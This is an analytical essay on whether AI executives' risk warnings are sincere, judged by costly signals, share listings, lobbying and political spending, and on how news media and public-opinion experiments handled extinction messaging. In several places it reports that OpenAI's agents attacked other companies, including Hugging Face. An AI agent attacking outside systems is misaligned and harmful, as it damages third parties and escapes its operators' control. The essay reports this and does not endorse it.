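American courts mostly exclude second-hand testimony, but they admit some statements against the speaker's interest, on the theory that few people invent things that could cost them money or send them to prison. The same logic applies to costly signals from companies, though Il Foglio points out that these must also be costly to imitate.

Giving up profit can be much stronger evidence of sincerity than giving a speech. Suppose a listener thinks an executive is as likely to be pretending as to be sincerely worried. A speech costs nothing, so 90% of sincere executives might give one, and so might 60% of pretenders. Hearing it should raise the listener's confidence that the executive is sincere from 50% to 0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%. If the executive instead abandons a profitable product, which perhaps 40% of sincere executives but only 5% of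 pretenders would do, confidence should rise to 0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.05), or about 89%. Cancelling something that was going to be cancelled anyway, which perhaps 90% of sincere executives and 80% of pretenders would do, should raise confidence only to about 53%.

Executives can be sincere in their warnings and still be wrong, so being 89% confident that one is sincere is not the same as being 89% confident that AI is dangerous. Someone who has spent a career on a technology may overestimate both the good and the harm it can do.

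Amodei's proposals differ in how much he would have to give up. Evaluators cost Anthropic money and reduce its secrecy and freedom to manage, and Il Foglio observes that this step binds the company that makes the promise. The other two steps would also bind Anthropic's competitors. Amodei writes that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". That may be a good reason to adopt it, but it also means he isn't making a sacrifice by asking for it.

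Under his theory of a "race to the top", even voluntary caution puts a company at less of a disadvantage. He says that many people join Anthropic because of its responsible practices and that rivals copy those practices to compete for staff. Zuckerberg likewise predicts that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. To the extent that they are right, caution is good for business, so a company's caution reveals less about its motives.

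Sacks told the companies that if they didn't want superintelligence, they could agree among themselves not to build it, according to The Indian Express. But Holland & Knight warns that such an agreement among competitors could be illegal. Each company could still stop on its own, and that sacrifice would be the strongest sign that it believes its own warnings, but none of the leading companies has done so.

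### What the companies did

The Indian Express reports that OpenAI paused some training of its most capable models for about two weeks in the summer of 2026 and put its largest planned training run on hold while it added safeguards. These delays set the company back in a close race. But they came after its own agents attacked other companies, when even managers indifferent to AI risk would have wanted to check their controls. In early September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra to selected customers.

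Anthropic gave up general sales of Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding security flaws, when it restricted access. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* points out that members of Anthropic's security consortium, Project Glasswing, got exclusive access. The restriction served its stated aim of giving defenders of important software time to repair it, but it also brought Anthropic influential partners and a reputation for having a model too powerful to sell. Meta's delay of Muse for several months may have cost it more than OpenAI's two-week delay cost OpenAI. Outsiders can't tell how much of that time was spent on safety and how much on ordinary product work.

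Statements about share offerings are easier to assess because they can be compared with earlier plans. On 12 September *Fortune* published Altman's statement that OpenAI wouldn't go public in 2026, which would be an "ill-advised moment" given what was happening in safety. He was asking investors and employees to wait for their money, apparently for the public's sake. But Exame's *Altman diz que IPO da OpenAI em 2026 seria "imprudente"* (2026) says the *New York Times* had reported in June that OpenAI was leaning towards 2027, and that one consideration was the fall in SpaceX's shares after its own listing. In August OpenAI's chief financial officer told staff that it would be a public company in 2027, with an earlier listing still possible. She added that the $122 billion it had raised in March gave it flexibility, according to Financial Express' *Sam Altman calls 2026 an ‘ill-advised moment’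 for OpenAI IPO, eyes 2027* (2026). Altman gave up the chance of an early listing, which had some value, but he was mostly giving a new reason for an existing plan.

Anthropic went ahead with its share listing on 19 November, less than ten weeks after Amodei's first essay and in the same month as his second. By then it had released Claude Fable 5.2, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra. The releases don't contradict Amodei, who had said that progress would still seem fast under pacing, but they make it hard for outsiders to tell whether either company has slowed down.

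Lobbying is another test, because it shows which rules a company will accept when they are about to bind it. In 2023, while Altman toured the world calling for regulation, *Time* published documents showing that OpenAI had pressed European officials to keep its general-purpose systems out of the AI Act's high-risk category. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the most expensive models to test for catastrophic harms. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's firm opposed it. Musk supported it, and Anthropic, after winning amendments, told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed it. A year later Anthropic endorsed a milder transparency bill, SB 53, which became law.

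This record fits poorly with the theory that the largest companies want regulation to protect them. SB 1047 exempted most start-ups because it applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train, yet most of the incumbents opposed it. The record better supports a narrower charge, that companies welcome regulation in general but resist the particular rules that would constrain them. OpenAI's behaviour matches this charge better than Anthropic's does.

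Political spending offers some evidence of whether AI companies and their executives mean their warnings. Leading the Future, a political group that opposes state AI regulation, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including Andreessen's firm and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Its first target was Alex Bores, a New York legislator who had sponsored an AI safety bill. Meta also set up political groups, with tens of millions of dollars. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic's gift was consistent with its warnings, while Brockman's support for Leading the Future was at odds with his company's. But Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors that month, and the gift was less than 0.1% of that amount.

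## How the news media reported these statements

Most people know an executive's essay or a president's speech only from news reports, in which journalists have chosen whom to quote and what to leave out. Researchers study these choices mainly through content analysis. They collect articles by keyword, and coders follow written rules to sort each article by topic, tone and sources. To test the rules, two coders sort the same articles, and the researchers calculate how much the coders agree beyond chance. On the usual scale, 1 is perfect agreement, and results below 0.8 support only tentative conclusions.

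### Whom journalists quote

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 factsheet by Brennen and Nielsen, examined eight months of reporting by six British news outlets and found that nearly 60% of the articles were about a company's product, announcement or initiative. *Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covered 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, published in the year to June 2022 and coded by three graduate students. For *Who dominates the discourse on text-generative artificial intelligence?* (2026), the German team of Lüders, Promies and colleagues used software to find every personal name in 905 newspaper articles about text-generating AI, then classified the people quoted by hand. *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence* (Barakat, 2024) looked only at *The New York Times*.

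| Study | Coverage | What the researchers counted | Industry | Academics and other outside experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen | 6 British outlets, 8 months | Different sources | 33% | 17% (academics) |
| Vicsek and colleagues | 3 US newspapers, July 2021 to June 2022 | Articles citing at least one | 75% | 64% |
| Lüders and colleagues | 10 German newspapers and magazines, November 2022 to April 2024 | Appearances by quoted speakers | 30% | 30% (scientists) |
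| Barakat | *The New York Times*, January to March 2024 | People quoted | 67% | At most 33% |

The studies counted different things, so the gap between Germany and New York is probably smaller than it looks. Barakat does not report the number of articles or any test of agreement between coders. The German parity between companies and science depends on how scientists with ties to outside interests are classified. When Lüders and colleagues counted them under companies, companies led by 34% to 25.5%, though some of those scientists may not have worked for companies. Politicians made up only 12% of the German appearances. Elon Musk appeared 33 times and Sam Altman 32 times, while more than four in five of the people quoted appeared just once.

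An academic presented as independent may have company ties. For the Reuters Institute's *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen and three colleagues searched coverage up to September 2019 in 114 news outlets for the names of the 150 most-cited AI academics in Britain and the 150 most-cited in the United States. The 16% with industry ties got 64.8% of the news mentions, about nine times as many per person as the others, but only 18.3% of the academic citations. More than half of the 300 were never mentioned.

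Journalists told the institute that this happens because deadlines push them back to people who have already given them a usable quote, companies send them stories every day, and some reporters lift quotes from other outlets. The researchers may also have been famous before they had the ties, since technology companies like to hire well-known researchers. Either way, a few familiar scientists come to represent a field of thousands, and when one of them changes their mind, it can look like a change in the field.

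Barakat found that *The New York Times* called people from technology companies "AI experts" but called a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". Critics from civil society often appeared as unnamed groups with worries.

The pause letter of March 2023 may have briefly changed whom German journalists quoted. Until then they had mostly quoted ordinary users of ChatGPT, such as teachers and pupils. In April, 35% of the speakers quoted were AI developers, 18% were people who assess the technology's consequences, such as ethicists and lawyers, and 15% were ordinary users. The release of GPT-4 a week before the letter could also explain the shift, which didn't last. The assessors became prominent again that summer, but Lüders and colleagues could find no event to explain this.

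### How much of the coverage was about catastrophe

Most studies of press coverage of AI don't support AI researchers' frequent complaint that the press is obsessed with killer robots. Brewer and colleagues report that 55% of American coverage between March and October 2020 presented AI as a tool of social progress, and 33% as a Pandora's box, a technology with runaway or catastrophic effects. Of the 208 articles that Vicsek and colleagues studied, 46% focused mainly on AI's benefits and 37% on its drawbacks. The most common criticism, in 53% of articles, was that AI didn't work well enough.

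Those three newspapers hardly used the terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" in the year before ChatGPT appeared, and when they did, they were usually criticising someone for exaggerating. Only a few articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and five mentioned mass unemployment. The idea was therefore unfamiliar to most readers when the signers of 2023 raised it, so in Zaller's terms the first messages had unusually little to compete with.

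An article's tone was closely related to its sources. When journalists cited only people with a stake in the product under discussion, 71% of articles were mainly positive, compared with 12% when they cited nobody with a stake. This doesn't prove that the choice of sources caused the tone, because a reporter covering a successful launch will naturally call the company. Articles that cited only people with a stake could still be critical, and 38% of those in *The New York Times* focused mainly on drawbacks, compared with 7% in *The Wall Street Journal*.

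News coverage of AI grew sharply after ChatGPT's release. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC, 2025) counted 293,729 mainstream articles about generative AI in European online media between January 2022 and July 2025. The tone became more mixed, but catastrophe remained a minority subject. Across news outlets in 27 countries, existential risks ranked fifth of six risk categories, ahead of only environmental risks and behind societal risks, legal and rights-related risks, harmful content, and effects on people's thinking.

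*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) uses an international sample of roughly 12,400 articles, but nearly two-thirds are American. *Forbes*, *Fortune* and *Business Insider* supplied 1,952 of the articles, compared with 366 from *The New York Times*. Much of the AI risk coverage in such a sample is business journalism written for investors and managers.

*Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* analyzed 18,032 English-language articles and found that journalists sometimes write as if language models think like people, but usually don't, and that this varies more by outlet than by region. Lee and Park (2026), in *Framing Generative AI*, found that *The New York Times* and *The Wall Street Journal* attributed responsibility for ethical problems to society more often than to individuals. That makes a warning harder to act on, because no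 particular company or official has to answer it.

Nielsen reviewed this research in May 2024 in *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* and judged the coverage generally positive and led by industry. He also cites a dissenter, the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who describes an "AI panic" in which journalists emphasize speculative extinction risks over discrimination and pollution. Both can be right if the few articles about extinction are read much more widely than the rest. For example, if 95 of 100 articles are product stories with 10,000 readers each and five are about extinction with 200,000 readers each, extinction accounts for 5% of the coverage but 51% of the reading.

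Published research also lags behind events. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes the large-scale study of AI discourse as still a small field, and few of the studies above reach 2025. Commercial monitoring is quicker. The media-intelligence company CARMA assessed 6,006 articles published from January to June 2026 by 500 leading outlets in 45 markets. The sample could provide a baseline for the alarm that followed, but it ends just before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and CARMA has an interest in the findings because it sells media analysis.

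### Why the counts say little about readers

Content analysis can't show who read past the headline, what they already believed or what they remembered a month later. If worried people choose worrying articles, concern and coverage will rise together even if the articles don't change anyone's opinion.

Brewer and colleagues surveyed the same Americans twice. People who followed technology news were more likely to describe AI in terms of progress and also more likely to describe it as a Pandora's box. They seem to have picked up both ways of thinking from the news, and counting only which frame was more common would have missed this. Surveying people twice helps establish whether the news habits or the views came first, but people who follow technology news still differ from those who don't in ways that surveys can't fully measure.

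In *How Media Coverage and Elite Communication Shape Public Opinion on AI Regulation*, Mitts and Raviv (2024) analysed American coverage of AI and the cues elites gave about it, then ran an experiment within a representative national survey. They randomly varied both the message and its source to separate the effect of an argument from the effect of the person making it. They registered their plan in advance, which reduces the risk of selective reporting, and measured support for regulation partly through what participants did as well as what they said. The study covered racial bias in automated decisions, the automation of jobs and the social effects of language models, so it is better suited to examining how AI regulation becomes partisan than whether people take extinction seriously.

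### From one sentence to a headline

The Center for AI Safety kept its May 2023 statement to one sentence, short enough for any news outlet to print in full, but headline writers still had to shorten it. *The New York Times* ran the headline "A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn", and *The Washington Post* ran "AI poses 'risk of extinction' on par with nukes, tech leaders say". *The Verge*, *Ars Technica* and *TechCrunch* also mentioned extinction in their headlines.

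The statement's main claim is that reducing the risk should be a global priority. None of the five headlines contains the word "priority", and they reported how dangerous AI is rather than what the signers recommended governments work on. The *Post* also changed the comparison. The signers had listed AI alongside nuclear war as something deserving attention, which doesn't imply that the two are equally dangerous. Signers who thought extinction unlikely might well have objected to the *Post*'s headline.

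The headlines also changed who seemed to be speaking. Although the organisers had put scientists first, only *The Verge* mentioned researchers in its headline. The other outlets named "industry leaders", "tech leaders", "OpenAI execs" and "OpenAI's Altman and other AI giants". Five headlines are not a representative sample, but they came from large outlets that others often copy.

Some outlets were quickly suspicious of the statement. On 2 June *The Atlantic* ran an article by Matteo Wong headlined "AI Doomerism Is a Decoy". On 11 June *Salon* published a piece by the philosopher Émile Torres about what "tech-bros" were really worried about, and the next day *MIT Technology Review* called for attention to "the real AI risks". It quoted Timnit Gebru, who objected to hearing such warnings from the "same people who have poured billions of dollars into these companies". Her objection is reasonable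 against Altman but has little force against a university professor with no company. Famous executives had helped to get the statement onto front pages, but their prominence there also gave critics their best argument, because a reader who saw only the headlines would have thought that executives had written it.

Reporters also asked officials about the concern. In March 2023 Peter Doocy of Fox News asked the White House press secretary, Karine Jean-Pierre, about Eliezer Yudkowsky's claim that "literally everyone on Earth will die". She laughed and remarked on his delivery. Asked about the one-sentence statement two months later, she replied soberly that the risks of AI had to be mitigated before anyone could seize its opportunities. The two answers are hard to compare because Yudkowsky's claim was far more extreme and Doocy's question was partly a joke, but it is also harder to laugh at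 a list of signatories headed by Hinton than at one man's prediction.

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) describes the statement as apparently the most successful of its kind at attracting public and media attention, but finds little strong evidence that such warnings made people more interested in regulating AI. The paper argues for campaigning on more concrete harms, so this reading favors its own argument.

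### Two sides of a probability

Reporters who can't judge a technical dispute often quote one person from each side. Improve the News' *Tech CEOs, AI Experts Warn of Existential Risk* makes this two-sided format explicit. The site, which Max Tegmark founded, summarised the May 2023 news and then presented two narratives. "Narrative A" was that advanced AI may become impossible to control and policymakers should focus on safety. "Narrative B" was that AI offers a revolutionary way to tackle inequality and climate change, and must stay on its current track.

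The two narratives are compatible, since AI could help with the climate and also get out of control. The second is an argument against setting AI back, which the statement's signers hadn't proposed. Readers come away thinking that one camp is for AI and another is against it, although many signers were building the technology.

Research on climate reporting is usually cited as a warning against this format. Maxwell and Jules Boykoff found in 2004 that about 53% of sampled articles in leading American newspapers gave roughly equal attention to human and natural causes of global warming, although most climate scientists already attributed it to human causes. AI is different because its experts do disagree, so a journalist who quoted only Hinton would also mislead readers.

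Two-sided articles are poorly suited to reporting probabilities. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% thinks it probably won't happen, but may also think it the most important problem in the world. A two-sided article has to present that researcher as either a doomer or a sceptic. *The Economist* handled this better in an editorial in April 2023, a month before the one-sentence statement. It reported that nearly half the researchers in the 2022 AI Impacts survey gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, while a quarter put the chance at zero. This showed readers how opinion was spread and took no more space than two quotations.

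### Journalists with opinions of their own

News organisations also take positions. *Less hype, more drama*, a University of Manchester study of three newspapers, treats AI coverage as a drama in which journalists are among the actors. It finds comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three papers.

In June 2023 the scientific journal *Nature* published an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". It argued that talk of extinction suited technology companies and got in the way of regulating harms that were already happening. Few other publications can give a scientific concern as much standing as *Nature* can, and it was trying to deny that standing to concern about extinction less than a month after two of the best-known people in the field had signed the statement.

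Two *New York Times* columnists made the most influential arguments on the other side in March 2025. Introducing an interview with Ben Buchanan, who had advised Joe Biden on AI, Ezra Klein said that people from AI labs and government kept telling him AGI was about to arrive, probably within two or three years, and that he thought they were right. Ten days later Kevin Roose, who covers technology, predicted that one or more companies would claim to have built AGI, probably in 2026 or 2027 and possibly sooner. It is easier to predict such a claim correctly than to predict the technology itself. Roose also said that most people and institutions were unprepared, and that it was safer to prepare too early than too late.

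Neither man was selling AI, and Klein is known mainly for writing about politics and policy. He was a better messenger than any executive for liberal readers who distrusted Silicon Valley. But he was vouching for a belief he had got largely from insiders, much as Ursula von der Leyen did that May.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and a persistent critic of the industry's claims, replied to Klein that AGI probably wasn't two or three years away, because language models still invented facts and reasoned unreliably. A month later the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI as Normal Technology* that even very capable AI would change society over decades, because institutions adopt new tools slowly. Faster progress in the models is strong evidence against Marcus's objection but much weaker against theirs.

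Publishers also have money at stake. *The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. News Corp, which owns *The Wall Street Journal*, signed a licensing deal with OpenAI in May 2024. Readers who discount Altman's warnings because of his interests could fairly ask whether the interests of the newspaper that prints them affect its coverage, though neither the lawsuit nor the deal shows that a columnist slanted an argument.

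### What newsrooms did with "SI"

Donald Trump pressed journalists to adopt his new name for AI, although his order binds only the executive branch and leaves news organisations free to write what they like, as IBTimes UK's *Trump Calls AI "A Very Bad and Inaccurate Name* (2026) points out. On 8 October he wrote that the White House considered anyone who used the old term "THE ENEMY", but he named no consequences, according to The Korea Times' *Trump says anyone who does not call AI 'super intelligence'* (2026). On 27 October he demanded to know when *The Wall Street Journal* would switch, and promised to ban the old name in "all relevant documents, and everything else", as Reuters reported in The Korea Times' *Trump says he will ban term artificial intelligence* (2026).

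The threat had a precedent, as the White House had shut out the Associated Press after the agency declined to adopt "Gulf of America", according to iDNES.cz's *Trump považuje za nepřítele každého, kdo nepoužívá termín superinteligence*. In October the secretary of state, Marco Rubio, urged a journalist to say "super intelligence", according to *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026), in which the Russian site 72news.ru relays a report in *The Atlantic*. The article adds that Trump himself said "AI" in an interview that month.

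Private outlets that covered the dispute mostly reported on the term "SI" without adopting it. Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) kept using "AI" and warned that scientists already use the new name for machines that surpass people at every task. Even the conservative site Townhall, in *Donald Trump Just Declared War on This Term* (2026), put both names in quotation marks and otherwise wrote "the technology".

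Voice of America, the US government-funded broadcaster, did adopt the term. In a late November report, VOA introduced it as "SI (commonly known as artificial intelligence or AI)" and used it in subheadings such as "SI leaders warn against surrendering human control", but also wrote "AI errors" and "AI researchers" in its own voice.

The larger problem was that the report used similar words for two different things. It covered Alexandr Wang's essay, in which "superintelligence" means a system far beyond any human, and a congresswoman's call to ban "artificial superintelligence". A few paragraphs later, it said that Trump opposed any attempt to "control or stifle" superintelligence and was proud that America led the world in it. Under the definition in his own order, Trump was talking about all AI, but a reader could easily conclude that the United States already had the system Wang feared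 and that the president had refused to let anyone control it.

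## Experiments on what is said: extinction, jobs, race and benefit messages

Experiments can establish what readers take from a message, which counting newspaper articles can't. Researchers randomly assign people to read different messages, or none, and then ask everyone the same questions. Because the assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck probably comes from the message. The experiments below mostly vary what people read, while other researchers have kept the wording constant and changed the speaker.

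### The distraction hypothesis

Critics of extinction warnings often claim that the warnings draw attention away from harm AI is already doing. Researchers call this the distraction hypothesis. *Nature* relied on this claim in its June 2023 editorial. *Big bang, low bar*, an article disputing that editorial, quotes a *Washington Post* piece from the following week, in which critics complained that worriers obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

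Hoes and Gilardi (2025), two political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether this happens to readers. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* reports three online experiments they ran through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, and nobody could take part twice.

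Participants were divided into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with their opening lines, one group on AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another on present harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third on AI's benefits. The fourth group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in writing quality.

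Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first study they rated only AI's "capability" of causing each outcome. Hoes and Gilardi decided that this question mixed up how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they added separate questions about each outcome's likelihood within ten years and its impact if it happened.

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. A p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the observed one if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually call a result significant when it is below 0.05. With 69 tests, about three would be significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect (69 × 0.05 = 3.45), so they also calculated adjusted p-values, which set a stricter test.

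| What participants rated | Study | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate risks | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
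| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate risks | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The extinction headlines raised belief that AI could cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven effects on ratings of immediate risks were also positive, though only one was statistically clear. If the headlines had distracted people from immediate risks, those ratings would have fallen.

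The exception is the drop of 0.42 in Study 2, which narrowly missed significance after adjustment. It did not recur in the larger Study 3. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop as large as 0.42 looks unlikely but a small one remains possible. Hoes and Gilardi write that they found no "consistent evidence" of distraction, which is more cautious than their title. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes likewise says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present ones. Some readers dropped the caution. The LessWrong post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* says the distraction claim "simply is not true".

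In every group, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. Human extinction would surely be worse than biased software, so perhaps many participants weren't picturing it literally, or had already given job losses the top rating and couldn't rate extinction any higher.

A more basic limit of the experiments is that participants can give both kinds of risk a high rating, but critics of extinction talk are often worried about competition for scarce things, such as research grants, front-page space and legislators' time. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, makes this distinction. It treats the Zurich result as evidence against distraction in individuals but considers the effects on funding, expertise and regulatory attention unresolved. It also cites Domínguez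 Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A ministry with time for only one AI bill might well neglect discrimination to address extinction, even if every voter worries about both.

### Full articles about benefits and risks

In May 2024 a team at Georgia State University ran an experiment using full articles rather than headlines, and published it in *Science Communication* in 2025. The American participants all first read a one-line definition of AI. Then 829 of them read a 426-word mock news article about how AI could bring better diagnoses, more efficient work, safer streets and personalised lessons. Another 877 read a 405-word article about the harm AI could do in the same areas, including serious errors, unfeeling robots, surveillance and pupils who never learn to write. The remaining 1,330 read only the definition.

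On a seven-point scale, the benefits article raised people's rating of AI's effects on daily life by 0.40 points, and the risks article lowered it by twice as much, 0.80 points. The risks article also raised support for federal regulation, but only by 0.21 points, and produced a 0.31-point increase in agreement that scientists should understand all the problems before releasing more AI. The benefits article didn't reduce support for regulation. In a separate experiment about AI's effects on the environment, positive messages did reduce that support, so good news may weaken demand for rules when it concerns the specific harm the rules would address.

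A message that makes people dislike a technology thus seems to have a much weaker effect on whether they want rules for it. The two attitudes are still related. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey in seven countries, found that people who saw AI as a high risk were more supportive of regulating it, and that their political ideology made no difference.

The Georgia State figures warrant caution for two reasons. The published text gives identical effects (+0.24 and −0.67) for two questions, whether AI's benefits outweigh its risks and whether to support its further development, so one pair may be a copying error. The team also removed anyone who spent less than 30 seconds on the article, a rule it could not apply to the control group, which had no article to read. If the team intended the three groups to be the same size, it lost more than a third of the people given an article.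 Those who remained were the more patient readers, who may have differed from the control group to begin with.

The risks article wasn't mainly about extinction either, and it combined so many dangers that nobody can tell which one caused its effect. An earlier American experiment came closer to isolating the effect of mentioning extinction. One sentence warning that AI "could spell the end of humanity" lowered support for developing AI from 58% to 55%, and one about solving the world's problems raised it to 59%.

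### What happens when people also read the other side

Neither the Zurich nor the Georgia State experiment included replies to its messages. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a rougher test that did. AI Impacts, the group that surveys machine learning researchers, asked members of the American public for the probability that very advanced AI would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment, then asked again after each person had read one of eleven short arguments.

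In the first round, counterarguments appeared under each argument. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimate, 7 raised it and 12 didn't change it. Many of those who lowered it had called the argument fairly compelling. In the main round, 500 people read the arguments without counterarguments. Of these, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% didn't change it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

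AI Impacts compared separate rounds and didn't assign the counterarguments at random, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Still, the first split, 21 to 7, is hard to attribute to chance. If people who moved were equally likely to go either way, a split that lopsided would happen about once in 80 tries. By the same calculation, the split in the main round, where roughly 100 moved up and 75 moved down, would happen about once in 14. The evidence that the arguments worked unopposed is therefore weaker than the evidence that they failed when someone answered them. Outside an experiment, someone usually answers them, as in September 2026, when readers who saw Dario Amodei's warning often saw Donald Trump's mockery of it within days.

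One of the eleven arguments was a dummy, which claimed only that AI might contribute a great deal to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling argument that AI threatened humanity, but it was among the worst at raising their estimates. People may call a message compelling just to be polite.

The argument that experts see a substantial chance of extinction, such as 5%, did worst. The public's median estimate beforehand was 11%, and a commenter on the post suggested that the lower figure reassured people. If so, publicising surveys of researchers could make some people less afraid.

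### An hour at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports much larger shifts in opinion. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He made his case for 13 minutes, discussed it for 35 minutes with the physicist Greg Kestin, who raised counterarguments, and then took questions. The audience answered the same anonymous survey before and after the event.

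Of about 180 people present, 89 completed both surveys. Their median estimate of the chance of catastrophe from unimpeded AI development rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band, and the mean from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among 15 people who had known little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

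The jump in the median exaggerates the change, because the survey offered only seven bands and 54 of the 89 people chose the same band both times. The lack of a control group is a bigger problem. An hour spent thinking about any danger might make it seem more likely, and people who have just listened to a speaker may give the answer they think he wants. Kestin and Soares calculate that the data are 3,734 times more likely if upward shifts were more common than downward ones. This makes luck an implausible explanation, but it doesn't show whether Soares's arguments persuaded people or they were just being polite.

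The audience also didn't resemble the public. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed with the 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024. People with no interest in the subject are unlikely to attend an evening lecture on it. The result is incomplete even for that audience, because 91 of the 180 people didn't complete both surveys. If those 91 had kept their views, the mean change for the whole room would have been about 3 points (6.4 × 89 ÷ 180).

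Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits, including the self-selected audience and the social pressure. Soares was also measuring the effect of his own talk. A stronger design would have invited more people than the hall could hold, chosen the attendees by lottery and also surveyed those who weren't chosen.

### Why people can believe a warning and do nothing

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Philip Trippenbach of the Seismic Foundation and three colleagues tried to find out which messages would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting their representative. They surveyed 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025 using maximum difference scaling. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and chose the strongest and weakest in each set. There were 18 messages, three each about jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, mental health, inequality and existential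 risk.

Messages about jobs ranked first, and messages about children also did well. Existential risk ranked last overall and last or second to last in most demographic groups, though 18–24-year-olds ranked it fourth of six. Trump voters were relatively receptive to the messages about weapons.

This result and the Zurich finding that extinction headlines raised concern can both hold, because the two teams measured different things. Hoes and Gilardi compared people who had read a message with people who hadn't, while Trippenbach and his colleagues compared messages with one another. One message had to rank last, even if all 18 would get people to sign. Suppose a voter's worry about extinction is 3 out of 10 and their worry about jobs is 8. If a warning raises their worry about extinction to 4, Hoes and Gilardi would record an effect of one point, but in a forced choice the voter would pick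 jobs both before and after the warning.

The headlines changed what people believed AI could do, but political action depends more on salience, meaning how an issue ranks against everything else people care about, and extinction ranks low to begin with. Search data suggest the same. According to *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" peaked in late May 2023, when the one-sentence statement appeared, but the number was tiny, and the Bletchley Park summit that November had little effect. Searches for "AI suicide" rose far higher in August 2025 after news of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them.

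Part of the reason may be that extinction has no victims yet. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment in which every story about harm from AI increased concern, but stories about an identifiable person increased it significantly more than stories about statistics, apparently because participants found them more vivid. Trippenbach and his colleagues offer another explanation, that people avoid thinking about their own deaths, but acknowledge that nobody has tested it on AI. They also credit *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, with changing public opinion, and explain this exception by saying that viewers had grown up with pictures of Hiroshima. If they are right, a visible AI disaster could change the ranking, and they did their survey nine months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

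A message about jobs can rank first and still prompt few letters to Congress. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their jobs but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, not something to demand from politicians. Trippenbach and his colleagues hope that anger over present harms will lead to audits, testing and liability rules that also guard against catastrophe, but they admit that campaigns might stop at age limits for chatbots.

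Other professional communicators have also moved away from messages of doom. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) advises campaigners to avoid narratives of inevitable harm and explain how people could design AI to serve the public. The nonprofit also tested definitions of AI, reported in its *Methods Supplement Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026). The two that worked best taught people that AI detects patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as sentient. Seeing AI this way may help people recognize that companies are responsible for what they build. It may also make loss of control sound like science fiction, although a system doesn't have to be conscious to escape its operators.

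In these experiments, researchers mostly asked how likely, how bad or how motivating a danger was, so the results don't settle whether the public sees extinction as a legitimate concern. To test legitimacy, researchers would ask people whether officials should consider the concern, or whether a neighbour who worried about it was being reasonable.

### Messages about China

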